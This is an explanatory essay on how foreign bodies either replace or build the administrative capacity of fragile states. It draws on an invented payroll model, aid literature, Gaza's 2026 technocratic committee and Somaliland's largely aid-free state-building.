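# Capacity substitution and capacity building by outside administrators of fragile states

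## What it means to replace a state's capacity and what it means to build it

Capacity substitution means that outsiders do a state's work in place of its own officials. Capacity building is outside help that leaves those officials able to do more of the work themselves. United Nations missions, foreign governments, development banks, charities and private contractors do both, mostly in poor countries and countries coming out of war, and often in the same programme under the same name. Denney, Mallett and Benson (2017), in *Service delivery and state capacity*, put spending on "capacity development", the usual official term, at about $15 billion a year, a quarter of all aid. The Center for Global Development's *Rethinking Technical Assistance* puts spending on technical cooperation, an overlapping category, at an average of 13 percent of aid between 2018 and 2022. Neither figure separates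 spending on capacity building from spending on substitution.

### One payroll office, three kinds of help

The definition of capacity agreed on by the rich donor countries of the OECD includes the ability of whole societies to manage their affairs. DFID, then Britain's Department for International Development, reprinted that definition in a 2013 guidance note. For a government, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the state's own staff and offices can carry out a given function without outside help. A state may have plenty of capacity to collect customs duty and none to run a hospital.

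A fragile state is one that cannot reliably provide security, justice or basic services, often after a war. Denney and colleagues point out that once donors define fragility as a lack of capacity, capacity development becomes the cure almost by definition, and donors overlook other causes, such as who holds power and who profits from a weak ministry. An outside administrator is a foreign or international body that performs or directs state functions in a territory, such as a UN mission that governs by decree or a firm that runs one office for a ministry.

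Suppose a war has ended and a government owes wages to 60,000 teachers, nurses, police and soldiers. Fire has destroyed the staff register, and only four of the payroll office's twenty clerks have come back.

In capacity substitution, an outside firm might run a payroll by renting a building, bringing its own software, compiling a new list and paying everyone. In capacity supplementation, outsiders fill a specific gap and local officials keep the function. For example, the clerks could stay in charge of the payroll while a specialist rebuilds the register, which nobody in the office knows how to do, and then leaves. In capacity building, the clerks run each month's payment themselves, badly at first, and an adviser goes through the errors with them and does a little less every month.

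*Towards reimagined technical assistance* (Nastase, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the outside adviser as a doer, a partner or a facilitator. A doer delivers outputs that can be specified in advance, and local staff learn little or nothing. A partner may pass on knowledge, depending on the contract and the people. A facilitator is there to help local staff learn, and the government has to lead. The paper treats these roles as a continuum, and one team can take on several of them in the same week. In practice, the roles differ in who would do the work, such as running next month's payroll, if the advisers were absent.

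Substitution is reasonable when a government needs a task done only once. Governments often hire firms to build computer systems, for example, and few people would expect a ministry to train its own programmers for the job. Substitution becomes a problem when the function is permanent.

### Skill, routine and authority

To run a payroll, a state needs clerks who can work out a teacher's pay, with its allowances and deductions. It also needs an office where the register closes on a fixed day, a second person checks changes against the schools' own returns, and a newcomer can find the files. These skills and routines achieve little without authority and money. The law must prevent anyone from drawing a wage without an entry in the register, the treasury must release the cash on time, and the minister must back a clerk who removes soldiers a colonel has invented from the list.

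DFID makes a similar division between individuals, organisations and institutions, by which it means the formal and informal rules that organisations work under. It says training and equipment can improve an organisation, but lasting change may require different rules and incentives. Much outside help does not reach these. Denney and colleagues, drawing on research in eight countries that included Sierra Leone, Nepal and South Sudan, found that training was the default tool of capacity development and that programmes tended to overlook power and politics. In the payroll office, such a programme would train twenty clerks without stopping the colonel from collecting.

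Outsiders can also replace capacity at one level and leave the other levels alone. A foreign clerk who enters data under a local director leaves the director's authority intact. A foreign controller who must countersign every payment takes authority away from local officials, but may leave local clerks all the work and the practice that comes with it.

### Wages this month, an office in ten years

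A nurse who hasn't been paid since the ceasefire needs wages now, and a child due a measles vaccine cannot wait for a ministry to learn how to run a cold store. Unpaid police may start taking money from people at roadblocks. But building a competent office takes years. DFID, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, says that the institutions a country needs to escape fragility could take a generation to develop.

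The two aims also compete for the same few people. Four clerks who must pay 60,000 wages by Friday have no time to learn a new ledger, and an adviser facing the same deadline will do the sums herself because that is quicker than explaining them. Clerks also learn by making mistakes, but a mistake in the payroll can leave a family without money.

Pressure from above mostly favors quick results over building institutions. Nastase and colleagues observe that donors have to show results to their taxpayers, and the contractor has to show results to the donor at each annual appraisal. Local politicians, short of time and political capital, generally choose quick results too and put off building the institution.

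*State-building and human resources for health in fragile and conflict-affected states* (2015) cites a harsher conclusion that the scholar Sinclair Dinnen drew from Solomon Islands. He found that the more money and personnel an intervention brings, the greater the risk that it ends up "sucking out" local capacity. He regards services and capacity as equally essential to a state, but sees a trade-off between restoring services quickly and building capacity. The trade-off need not be total, though. Unpaid police can bring down a government before anyone has trained its payroll office, so a fast takeover may provide the years that building capacity requires. Most of the criticism concerns whether anyone then uses those years to build it.

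### From the expert and his counterpart to the sovereignty gap

The first generation of aid programmes put foreign experts into posts in newly independent countries and paired each with a local counterpart, who was meant to learn on the job and take over when the expert left. Grevstad and Hauglin (1994) state in *Technical Cooperation in Transition*, a review for the Norwegian foreign ministry, that this strategy failed. Local staff replaced some experts, but most African countries still depended on foreigners for core functions of public administration. By 1990 donors were spending $3.5 billion a year on technical cooperation in sub-Saharan Africa.

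Elliot Berg's *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), a study of Africa that he wrote with the UN Development Programme, became the landmark statement of the case. As Grevstad and Hauglin summarise it, Berg blamed the relationship between donor and recipient more than the experts. Donors decided what to supply and supplied it free, as a package. A ministry then has little reason to ask whether an adviser is worth his cost, since it cannot spend the money on three local accountants instead. Meanwhile, civil servants worked under such poor conditions that many left or took private work on the side to make ends meet, which made it hard to learn from the experts.

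Berg accepted that substitution could continue under certain conditions. He argued that many so-called advisers were already filling gaps and that donors should admit it. There should be a clear understanding that local staff would replace the outsiders in phases, governments should run training programmes to prepare for this, and the outsiders should hold ordinary line posts in the national administration. His position conflicted with the principles that the OECD's donors had endorsed in 1991, under which they were to avoid gap-filling.

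The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *State-Building* (2004) that donors want both to strengthen the local ministry and to get the service to people. When these goals conflict, they choose the service, because their own funders reward that. In his view, an agency that bypasses a weak ministry for this reason not only fails to build capacity but helps destroy what capacity there was.

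A year later, the complaint came from people on the receiving side. Ashraf Ghani had been Afghanistan's finance minister from 2002 to 2004, and his two co-authors had worked there as advisers. *Closing the Sovereignty Gap* (Ghani, Lockhart and Carnahan 2005) starts from the gap between the legal sovereignty that other states assume when they sign a treaty with a government and what that government can actually do. It lists ten functions of a modern state, including a legitimate monopoly on force, the management of public finances and the rule of law, and proposes scoring each country on all ten every year to show whether the combined efforts of outsiders were narrowing or widening the gap. Such an index would need careful design, because a payroll that a foreign firm runs well produces the same outputs as one run by a strong state.

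Ghani and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. Companies that supply technical assistance earn more by standing in for officials indefinitely than by teaching them and becoming redundant. Donors also allocate aid one year at a time, even to countries that have received it for four to six decades. Ghani and colleagues ask for a time frame closer to ten years. Like Berg, they accept substitution, provided that an agreement sets its scope and duration and includes a plan for the state to take over the function.

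These arguments seem to have changed the language of aid more than its practice. According to Nastase and colleagues, no donor can now publicly admit to capacity substitution, even in the most deprived places. Some programmes have taken over so much of a public service that it would collapse without them, and the field's rhetoric leaves no room for a frank account of how that happened. Some of them work for Oxford Policy Management, a consultancy that provides such assistance, so this is an insider account.

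### The drain argument in five links

A programme that teaches nobody wastes an opportunity to build capacity. The drain argument is that outside help can do worse and leave a state with less capacity than it had before. The argument has five steps.

1. Outside bodies offer better pay than the state does. The firm that runs the payroll needs people who know the country's pay scales and speak its languages, and it hires them at its own rates.

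2. Skilled officials move to the outside bodies. The name for this is internal brain drain, because the people stay in the country and only the state loses them. In Mozambique virtually all the managers interviewed for *Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening* (2013) described the departure of health workers as the greatest single problem with donor money for separate disease programmes. *Crises are a perpetual restart* (2025), a comparison of maternal and newborn health policy in four fragile settings, reports the same loss of skilled staff to partner organisations as one cause of weak government. Both studies draw on interviews, and managers who stayed behind have reason to feel the loss keenly.

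3. Local offices do less real work and so learn less. A government that uses outsiders to replace its own functions will need more consultants in future, Oxford Policy Management's *Reimagining technical assistance* (2020) warns. This is practitioners' reasoning and not a measurement, but it is easy to believe of a payroll, where skill comes from the awkward cases: the widow's pension, the teacher who appears on two lists.

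4. Money, records and systems sit outside the state, in what the literature calls a parallel system. The register is on the firm's server, the wages pass through a donor's bank account, and the audit report goes to a foreign capital. DFID counts the bypassing of domestic budgets among the ways in which aid undermines the governments it supports, even when the individual project succeeds.

5. People and systems go when the outsiders leave. The contract ends, the software licence lapses, and the staff look for the next agency. In Liberia, before the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the health service kept hiring with outside support, and an interviewee in *Documenting the development, adoption and pre-ebola implementation of Liberia's integrated disease surveillance* (2023) called it a big mistake that the new workers never went onto the government's payroll. Trouble over salaries had already set off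 three strikes before the epidemic came.

Each link can fail separately. An agency may pay well but hire nobody from the government because it brings its own staff. Senior officials may leave while the office keeps its work, so that juniors move up and learn faster than they otherwise would. Outsiders may do every calculation themselves but record it in the government's own register, so the records stay when they leave. There may also have been little capacity to drain. Outside administrators go where states are weak, so a weak office in a country that has had them for twenty years does not prove that they weakened it. DFID describes the evidence on capacity development as fragmented and patchy, with few rigorous evaluations.

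Outside support for Rwanda's tax authority appears to have built capacity that lasted. DFID supported the authority for eleven years and paid for a building, computer and personnel systems, and expert advisers, all inside the authority. By DFID's account, tax collection rose sixfold over the period, the number of outside assistants fell from around ten to two, and Rwandans came to fill all the senior management posts. Performance held up after the support ended in 2010. Senior managers did leave, but they went to other parts of the Rwandan government, and three former staff became cabinet ministers. This account comes from the donor itself, and DFID gives part of the credit to the commitment of the Rwandans, which no donor can supply.

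The opposite outcome can be hard to see from outside, because an office may look as if it works after it has stopped working, or without ever having worked. This is called form without function or, in the academic literature, isomorphic mimicry. A payroll office, for example, may have an organisation chart, a procedures manual and new software while teachers still go unpaid. Nastase, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *Technical assistance*, a companion to their paper on advisers' roles, explain that governments can go on like this for years, partly because each new reform they adopt keeps foreign money and legitimacy coming, whether or not anything improves.

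## Deciding whether outsiders should take over a function

An outside body that finds a state function failing has four options. It can leave the function alone, perhaps while paying for it. It can advise local officials, who still do the work and make the decisions. It can supplement the local staff, or it can replace them. It is better to choose separately for each function than once for the whole country. For example, a mission might sensibly run the airport for two years but only advise the land registry.

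Leaving a function alone does not always end badly. Somaliland, the subject of the next section, built a state with little outside help. Four questions help outsiders choose between the options.

### Harm, skill, reversal and exit

The decision depends partly on how many people delay would harm and how soon. If a city's waterworks stops, people fall ill within days, while the harm from passing a new pensions law a year late is real but mostly repairable. The strongest reason for outsiders to take over is that delay would kill people, but a fair comparison includes the delay that outsiders cause themselves. A foreign contractor needs a tender, visas and interpreters, and may start later than the old staff would have if someone had sent them wages and diesel.

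Whether outsiders should take over a function depends partly on who can already do the work. Outsiders easily undercount these people because they miss staff who stopped coming to an unpaid job but are still in the country. Where the staff exist but lack money or spare parts, outsiders should supply those. *Public Service Reform in Post-Conflict Societies* (Blum and Rogger, 2020) describes a common pattern in which the public payroll grows after a war with unskilled recruits, while qualified professionals, the "missing middle", stay scarce. In that case, outsiders have reason to supplement one grade of staff but not to take over the whole office.

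The decision depends partly on whether outsiders can later hand the function back. A foreign team that uses the ministry's own files and forms can do this one desk at a time, but a team that sends the old staff home and starts afresh has nobody to hand back to. In Afghanistan, Blum and Rogger report, civil servants largely ran the treasury department by 2015, while the budget department still depended almost entirely on donor-paid staff. They credit the treasury's progress to new systems that built on accounting practices the staff already knew, and to a department head who was a civil servant and cared about training his people.

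A fixed date for the outsiders to leave puts pressure on everyone, but it can arrive before the local office is ready. A condition, such as "when the ministry can do this alone", can delay their departure indefinitely, especially if the outsiders judge whether the ministry has met it. Using both is safer, with someone other than the contractor testing what local staff can do.

The answers can conflict, as when delay would do great harm but a takeover would be hard to reverse. The sensible course then is to take over the smallest part of the work that prevents the harm. In the previous section's invented payroll office, a foreign firm could pay out this month's wages from whatever list the four remaining clerks can put together, and leave the clerks in charge of the register.

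### The case for taking over

The best argument for substitution is that people will die without it. Blum and Rogger accept this argument and report large gains from programmes that bypassed the state, such as an Afghan scheme in which charities ran basic health care.

Sometimes no local body can perform a function. Timor-Leste had to build its public service from scratch after it separated from Indonesia. Other functions need a neutral party more than a skilled one. Two armies that have just stopped fighting may each have people who can count votes or guard surrendered weapons, but neither army will trust the other's people to do it.

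Armed factions may also hold the posts. Liberia's interim administration divided the ministries among the warring parties as part of the peace process, and South Sudan took tens of thousands of former fighters into its public service and armed forces. Advising such a ministry may only strengthen the faction that controls it. Blum and Rogger note that politicians can use donor-funded training to reward their followers, since it often comes with travel and allowances. The drain argument is much weaker in these ministries, because they have little skilled work for outsiders to take away.

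But the factions received those posts in return for peace. An outside body that takes the posts away may also remove the reason to stop fighting. Blum and Rogger cite research suggesting that donors who push for more reform than the rival elites have agreed on can make a return to war more likely. The case for replacing captured offices is therefore strongest where someone can also restrain the armed factions.

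The usual reply to all three arguments is that temporary arrangements tend to last. Once outsiders deliver a service, the government faces less pressure to deliver it. When the money runs out, the state must either take on the outsiders' staff at salaries it cannot afford or lose them and their knowledge. Blum and Rogger quote a 2015 World Bank review that found no fragile state with a clear and coordinated exit strategy for capacity that donors had bought in. A decade after their wars, many governments still relied heavily on parallel systems for basic services.

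Timor-Leste, Sierra Leone and Liberia are exceptions. All three returned health care to public servants after an emergency phase in which charities provided most of it. Blum and Rogger suggest that politicians may dislike money they do not control and services that bring the state no credit. If so, outsiders are most likely to get stuck running functions that no politician wants back, and those are the ones that need a firm exit date.

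### An invented office of 100 officials

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. The office and all the numbers in it are invented. Each year its stock of skilled staff changes as follows:

Skilled staff next year = staff this year × (1 + g(1 − s) − q − p + b)

Here g is the yearly growth in skilled staff that comes from doing the work, and s is the share of the work outsiders do, so the office gets only g(1 − s). In addition, q is normal departures, p is the share of staff whom outside bodies hire away, and b is what additional training adds.

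Suppose g is 0.08 and q is 0.05. With no mission, the office grows by 3 percent a year, and 100 skilled officials become about 116 after five years. If outsiders do half the work and hire away a tenth of the staff each year, the yearly factor falls to 1 + 0.04 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.89, and about 56 officials are left after five years.

| What the outsiders do | s | p | b | Skilled officials after five years |
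|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 116 |
| Half the work, no hiring from the office | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| All the work, no hiring from the office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Half the work, and hire 10 percent of staff a year | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 56 |
| The same, with enough training to compensate | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 116 |

With these numbers, outsiders who do all the work but leave the staff in their jobs cause less harm than outsiders who do half the work and recruit from the office. If the mission left after five years and the office went back to growing at 3 percent a year, it would need about twenty years to recover from 56 to 100.

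How much training would cancel the harm? The office is no worse off than it would be without a mission if its yearly factor with the mission is at least as large as its factor without one:

1 + g(1 − s) − q − p + b ≥ 1 + g − q

The 1, the g and the q cancel on both sides, which leaves b ≥ gs + p. Training has to make up for the learning that officials lose when outsiders do a share of the work (gs) and for the people the outsiders hire away (p). In the example that is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, or fourteen additional skilled officials per hundred each year. The office gains only eight per hundred by doing all its own work, so few training programmes could add fourteen, and it would be much easier for the outsiders to hire fewer people away.

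The most doubtful assumption is that the office would do well if left alone. In a country just out of war, the government may be unable to pay anyone. Suppose that a quarter of the staff leave each year because of this. Without a mission, 100 officials shrink to about 39 in five years. A mission that gets wages paid, and so brings normal departures back to 5 percent, does better even though it leaves only 56. The condition becomes b ≥ gs + p − r, where r is the mission's reduction in normal departures. Here r is 0.20, larger than the 0.14 of harm, so the mission leaves the office better off even if it trains no one. A critic and a defender of the same mission may therefore disagree only about what would have happened without it.

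The formula also leaves out the people the service reaches in the meantime, and reaching them is the main reason to send a mission. It counts only staff, although an office also needs records, routines and the authority to act. It counts work done by outsiders only as lost learning, although a good adviser may teach while working. It assumes that officials who leave never return, but some may come back with better skills when the mission closes.

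### Gaza's committee and its 40,000 civil servants

In Gaza, outside powers have been making this choice about an entire government. In Resolution 2803 of November 2025, the UN Security Council endorsed the plan behind the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the armed movement that had ruled the territory since 2007. The Council welcomed the Board of Peace, which US President Donald Trump chairs, as a transitional administration, and authorised a committee of Palestinian technocrats to run daily affairs. That committee, the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, first met in Cairo on 15 January 2026. Its head is Ali Shaath, an engineer who used to work for the Palestinian Authority, which governed Gaza before Hamas and is still based in the West Bank.

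The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, counts fourteen committee members in *Hollow Promises* (2026), while Xinhua's *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern Gaza* (2026) gives fifteen. All have family roots in Gaza, according to Crisis Group, so the committee looks local, but its authority comes from outside. It answers to the Board's High Representative, the Bulgarian diplomat Nickolay Mladenov, whose office may supervise its budgets and its civil service and police appointments, and may make or repeal laws. The plan replaces the top of the government with a local committee under foreign supervision, but is much less clear about what happens at lower levels.

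Delay harms almost everyone in Gaza's population of 2.1 million. The Board of Peace's first report to the Security Council, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), reported that unemployment was about 80 percent in May and that most people were living in tents or makeshift shelters. But much of this harm comes from supplies not crossing the border, and a better administration cannot hand out medicine that has not arrived. Crisis Group cites data from UN agencies and others suggesting that less than half of the promised 600 aid trucks a day were entering, although Israel says that the target is being met.

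Gaza has plenty of people who can already do the work. Hamas's government employed about 40,000, including 10,000 police officers. *Hamas dissolves its government in Gaza to transfer power* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that when Hamas dissolved that government on 6 July, its media office announced that "only technical and professional staff" would stay on, and called them state employees ready to work under the committee. The committee seems to have wanted them. *First decision by the "technocrats' committee"* (Sama News) cites unnamed sources who said that American envoys had agreed to let it work with the existing ministry staff and pay them. Those to whom Israel objected would get early retirement or another settlement that protected their financial rights.

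The objection to keeping existing staff is that Hamas could control the administration through them. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, argued that while Hamas keeps its weapons, "any civilian government will of course operate as Hamas dictates". An unnamed committee official made a similar point to the Israeli channel i24NEWS, in *Le Hamas multiplie les obstacles face au comité technocratique pour Gaza*, saying that in a crisis Hamas's people inside the administration would follow Hamas. One anonymous quotation in an outlet from one side of the war is thin evidence, but the worry is reasonable. It applies much more to a police commander than to a midwife. The Board has treated the police separately, and by May the committee had made progress in vetting thousands of candidates for a new force. For schools, clinics and waterworks, the answers point towards keeping the staff, paying them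 and bringing in specialists to fill gaps.

Nobody has settled who would pay them. *Palestinian committee pledges to work towards lasting Gaza prosperity* (Hendawi, 2026) noted that the committee's mission statement did not mention funding. In May the Board of Peace listed adequate and predictable money among three conditions for the committee's success, and said that none of the three had yet been met. Sama News' sources spoke of open-ended funding with Arab and international guarantees, but the same article reports that the committee had decided to waive fees and taxes on local services and businesses. The waiver would help people who have lost nearly everything, but it would also leave every wage dependent on foreign donors. Washington suggested using some of the $5 billion in Palestinian tax revenue that Israel is withholding, but Israel's finance minister refused. By July, after Hamas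 had dissolved its government, employees were asking who would pay their salaries (Mohanna, 2026, *'Who will pay our salaries?'*). Gaza's greatest risk may be a rise in the formula's q, because unpaid employees leave.

The arrangement could also be hard to undo. In 2024 the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, refused to approve an earlier version of the committee, saying it would split Palestinian institutions. Crisis Group describes critics who fear a repeat of the history of the Palestinian Authority, which began in the 1990s as a provisional government and still exists. The Board's UN authorization expires at the end of 2027, but the committee is to serve until the Authority has completed its reforms. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has flatly rejected the Authority's return, so 2027 could end with nobody for the committee to hand over to.

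In early December 2026 the committee had still not entered Gaza. The Board of Peace blamed Hamas for this in May. Its November report put more of the blame on Israel, whose refusal to grant approvals was in effect keeping Hamas in power, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council*. On 29 November Israel's security cabinet agreed to let in an international stabilisation force, but its decision did not cover the committee or the new police, as The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) reports. Three days later Shaath said he hoped that Israel's signing of an agreement on the force's legal status would open the way, according to Berman's *Palestinian technocratic body* (2026). Meanwhile the committee, working from outside the territory, was planning emergency relief. Nearly eleven of the roughly twenty-three months between its first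 meeting and the end of 2027 had passed. In practice Gaza's public services have been left alone, the first of the four options, but without the money or supplies that might have made it work.

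## Somaliland: a state built with little outside help

Outsiders also left most government functions alone in Somaliland, but a working state developed there. Somaliland is the north-western part of Somalia, on the Gulf of Aden, and has roughly 6.2 million people. It was a British protectorate until June 1960, then an independent state for five days before it united with the former Italian colony to the south. In 1991 the Somali dictatorship fell, the central government collapsed, and Somaliland declared independence again. No member of the UN recognised it for the next 34 years. Donors could send food and doctors, but they could not officially fund its government.

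### Borama and Berbera

The Somali National Movement, the rebel army that took over in 1991, came mainly from the Isaaq, the region's largest clan family. After the dictatorship fell, the movement's fighters answered more to their own sub-clans than to the interim president, Abdirahman Ahmed Ali Tuur. Militias set up roadblocks and kept the tolls. One militia held the port of Berbera, which was the only place where a government could raise much tax because livestock exports to Arabia and imports of food and fuel passed through it. Tuur tried to take the port by force in 1992 but failed, and clan elders negotiated a settlement.

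In 1993 the elders called a national conference in the town of Borama. According to Weinstein's *Autonomous Recovery and International Intervention in Comparative Perspective* (2005), hundreds of representatives talked for five months. They replaced Tuur with Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, a former prime minister of Somalia, and agreed on the beel (clan) system, which had a president and a parliament whose seats were divided among the clans.

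Egal's own sub-clan lived around Berbera, an advantage Tuur had lacked. He got the customs duty by agreement, borrowed from livestock traders, and put militiamen on the payroll of a national army and police force. Fighting broke out again in 1994 and ended only after another long conference, which concluded in 1997. But when Egal died in office in 2002, his vice-president, who came from a minority clan, succeeded him without violence. The next year the new president won an election by 80 votes out of nearly 500,000. By then, according to Weinstein, more than half a million people had returned home and the government ran a basic administration over about 80 percent of the territory.

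### Taxpayers who could refuse

Eubank (2012), in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid*, argues that Somaliland's rulers shared power because they had no foreign money. Without recognition, the government was not eligible for aid, so it had to rely on local taxes. Most of what it could tax passed through one port, and Tuur's defeat had shown that it could not seize that port. It needed the consent of the clans and traders who controlled the trade, and in return they could demand seats in parliament and a say in who governed. Historians give a similar account of medieval and early modern Europe, where kings who needed money for wars conceded rights to the people who paid.

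The argument depends on the claim that if foreigners had paid Tuur's soldiers, the military stand-offs that pushed the clans into reconciliation would not have happened. *Peace-Building without External Assistance* (Eubank 2010), an earlier version of the work, warns that early aid for security, which donors often treat as the first priority, can cement the authority of an unrepresentative government. The claim about the stand-offs is plausible but cannot be checked. It also means that lives were lost in reaching the bargain, and that an outside body that stays away in the hope of a settlement like Borama has to accept the fighting that may come first.

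The argument that a lack of aid gives taxpayers leverage holds only if the ruler cannot take the money by force, and only for people who can withhold payment. A livestock exporter can take his animals to another port, but a herder who pays import duty through the price of rice cannot withhold it. One would therefore expect the government to listen to traders and clan elders first and to everybody else much later.

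The political scientist Sarah Phillips found something similar. In *Political Settlements and State Formation*, Phillips (2013) agrees that non-recognition shut the government out of most official grants and loans. But she describes extensive collusion between political and business elites, and says the public tolerated their capture of the economy because the settlement promised peace. The elites' reasons to cooperate were mostly local, while in the rest of Somalia foreigners spent vast sums to bring rivals to the negotiating table. In *When less is more*, Phillips (2016) adds that isolation made politicians and businessmen depend on one another for survival.

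In her book *When There Was No Aid* (2020), Phillips departs further from Eubank, doubting that strong institutions kept the peace at all. In her account, Somalilanders back away from fights because they know how weak their police and courts are and how easily the last war started. Devpolicy's review of the book, *Doing better without aid* (2021), takes it as a message to foreign advisers that their role is less significant than they think. If Phillips is right, anyone measuring state capacity can infer little from three decades of relative peace about how well Somaliland's offices work.

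### Autonomous recovery

Weinstein, also a political scientist, uses Somaliland as one example of what he calls autonomous recovery, in which a country achieves a lasting peace, a systematic fall in violence, and political and economic development after a war without international intervention. He expects this only under certain conditions: a group faces a serious threat to its survival, it has to raise revenue at home, and nobody outside will lower its costs. Somaliland is an imperfect fit because, as Weinstein notes, its clans struck bargains more out of a need for law and order than as a result of a military victory.

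Weinstein compares Somaliland with the south, where a UN operation with thousands of troops tried and failed to restore a central government from 1993 to 1995. Foreign governments and organisations sponsored fourteen rounds of peace talks in thirteen years. One round produced a national government in 2000, but its attempt to take control set off new fighting, and it was virtually defunct within two years. Weinstein cites the Somalia specialist Ken Menkhaus, who found that Somalis saw a revived central state as a prize that one side would win and the others would lose.

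Weinstein also compares African civil wars since 1975. Among those where the UN did not intervene, 46 percent did not restart within ten years, compared with a quarter of those where it did. But the UN does not intervene at random, and research he cites found that it is more likely to go where more people have died and where the state's army is small. By contrast, another study he reports found that UN peacekeepers lowered the risk of another war by 32 percent, though a decisive military victory lowered it by more than 80 percent.

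The greater weakness is how he picked his cases. Weinstein acknowledges that he chose countries where outsiders stayed away and a state emerged, and he suggests that others study the failures. Southern Somalia could be one of them. It had no foreign-backed government between the UN's departure in 1995 and the talks of 2000, and although Weinstein finds working local courts and town administrations there, no state comparable to Somaliland emerged. His other two successes, Uganda and Eritrea, look weaker now. In 2005 he already worried about restrictions on political parties in Uganda and on critics in Eritrea. Yoweri Museveni, who won Uganda's war in 1986, is still president, and Eritrea has never held a national election. Eritrea's rulers long prided themselves on managing without aid, which suggests that self-reliance alone does not make a government answer to its taxpayers.

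### Budgets in Hargeisa and Mogadishu

Somaliland never went entirely without aid. Around 2003 it received an estimated $15 million a year, all of it through international agencies. The government itself received none, and the tax argument depends only on that.

The foreign share has since grown. On 27 November 2025 the cabinet approved a budget for 2026 of 4.58 trillion Somaliland shillings, or about $424.5 million, as Duale, in *Somaliland Cabinet Endorses Record $424 Million Budget for 2026*, reports. It was the largest in the country's history. Somaliland Current's *Somaliland Council of Ministers approves the 2026 fiscal year budget* breaks it down:

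| Part of the 2026 budget | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 63% | $267 million |
| Local governments | 12% | $51 million |
| World Bank and African Development Bank projects | 17% | $72 million |
| Donor agencies | 8% | $34 million |

So a quarter of the plan, about $106 million, depends on foreign banks and donors. That is seven times the 2003 figure, without adjusting for inflation or for differences in how aid was counted.

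The central government's part of the 2026 budget is planned to be 11 percent larger than in 2025, but recent budgets have not gone to plan. The budgets of 2022 to 2024 ran an average deficit of 11 percent, according to Horn Tribune's *Somaliland cabinet approves the 2026 National Budget Estimates forecast* (2025). The finance ministry forecasts 22 percent more revenue than in 2024, but Dawan Africa's *Somaliland cabinet approves record $424.5 million draft budget* explains that half of this increase would only make up for earlier losses.

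Somalia's federal government in Mogadishu has a much larger budget than Somaliland's but raises a smaller share of it itself. Raxanreeb's *Somalia’s parliament approves $1.38bn national budget for 2026* reports that about 60 percent of the annual budget depends on outside assistance. The proposed 2026 budget included roughly $828 million in grants, of which more than $154 million was direct budget support, according to Dawan Africa's *Parliament begins review of Somalia’s $1.37bn budget proposal*. These sums leave out most of the cost of the African Union troops who have protected the government since 2007.

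The IMF says large, persistent aid cuts are straining Somalia's public finances. allAfrica's *Somalia: Puntland Unveils 2026 Budget* reports that in Puntland, the self-governing region east of Somaliland, the 2026 budget fell by about a third, from $466.8 million to $315.8 million, even though domestic revenue had risen by 16 percent.

### Other explanations

Somaliland may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with aid. The Isaaq are a majority there, while several clans of similar strength fought over Mogadishu and the southern river valleys. Puntland's history supports this explanation. It too has one dominant clan and a port, at Bosaso, and in 1998 its leaders formed a government after a three-month conference of their own. They first set up a police force to clear illegal checkpoints from the main road, because traders would not pay both the government and the militias. But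 Puntland had little aid at the time, so its history can't separate the effects of clan structure and of doing without foreign money.

Colonial history is a weaker explanation. Britain spent little on governing its protectorate and left clan elders much of their authority, while Italy governed the south more directly. This may have helped the elders who met at Borama. But elders in Puntland, which had been Italian territory, were also able to negotiate a government.

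Money from relatives abroad matters more. Remittances rebuilt houses, started businesses and paid for many of the imports on which the government charges duty, so part of the local tax base was foreign money. This does not contradict Eubank's argument, because the money went to households and a president had to ask them for a share. But a poor country without a large diaspora could copy Somaliland's arrangement and still have little to tax.

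The state that emerged was also small. Much of the early revenue went on wages for soldiers and police, many of them former militiamen, which kept the peace but left little for anything else. Defence and internal security are still among the 2026 budget's priorities. Charities, communities and private owners provided much of the schooling and health care. Somaliland's officials learned to collect duty, keep order and hold elections, and outsiders did far less of that work than they did in clinics. One would expect this pattern if officials learn by doing the work, but also if the government could afford only a few functions and chose those that kept it in power.

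The record on accountability is also mixed. In November 2024 the opposition candidate, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, known as Cirro, won the presidency and took office peacefully, which is rare in the region. But the election was two years late. Voters have elected the lower house of parliament only twice, in 2005 and 2021, and have never elected the upper house of elders. *Somaliland's authoritarian turn*, a scholarly article on politics and business there, describes restricted democratisation and an "oligopolistic state". That description fits Phillips's findings better than Eubank's, although Eubank's argument explains why the traders had the most to gain.

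### The war over Las Anod

The settlement's worst failure was in the east. Most people in and around the town of Las Anod belong to the Dhulbahante, a clan outside the Isaaq, and many never accepted Somaliland's independence. After protests and killings in the town, fighting began in February 2023. Clan leaders declared that they wanted to be part of Somalia, and Somaliland's army shelled the town. The war drove well over 100,000 people from their homes. In August local forces pushed the army out, and Somalia's federal government has since recognised a separate administration there.

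Eubank's argument, usually used to explain Somaliland's success, also helps to explain this defeat. The settlement rewards clans for the revenue they can withhold, so it offers least to the Dhulbahante, a poor clan on the edge of the territory, far from Berbera, that controls little the government needs to tax. The war also limits Phillips's explanation, since fear of another war did not prevent the fighting in 2023.

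### Recognition and new money

Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025. According to Africanews' *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026), it was still the only UN member to have done so when its first ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, the capital, in November 2026. Somalia, the Arab League, the African Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation objected. Somalia's president accused Israel of wanting a naval base. Somaliland officials have said they are open to an Israeli military base, but Cirro said recently that no talks had taken place.

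Somalilanders seem to see the danger of dependence. In *Somaliland's New Moment*, Valente quotes a man in Hargeisa who hoped that recognition would bring investment and "not dependency", and a woman in Berbera who feared that the country would become a geopolitical pawn. Recognition by one country does not bring membership of the World Bank or the IMF, so large loans to the government are still some way off. JNS's *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* reports that Israel's prime minister spoke of cooperation in water, agriculture, technology and security when Cirro opened the embassy.

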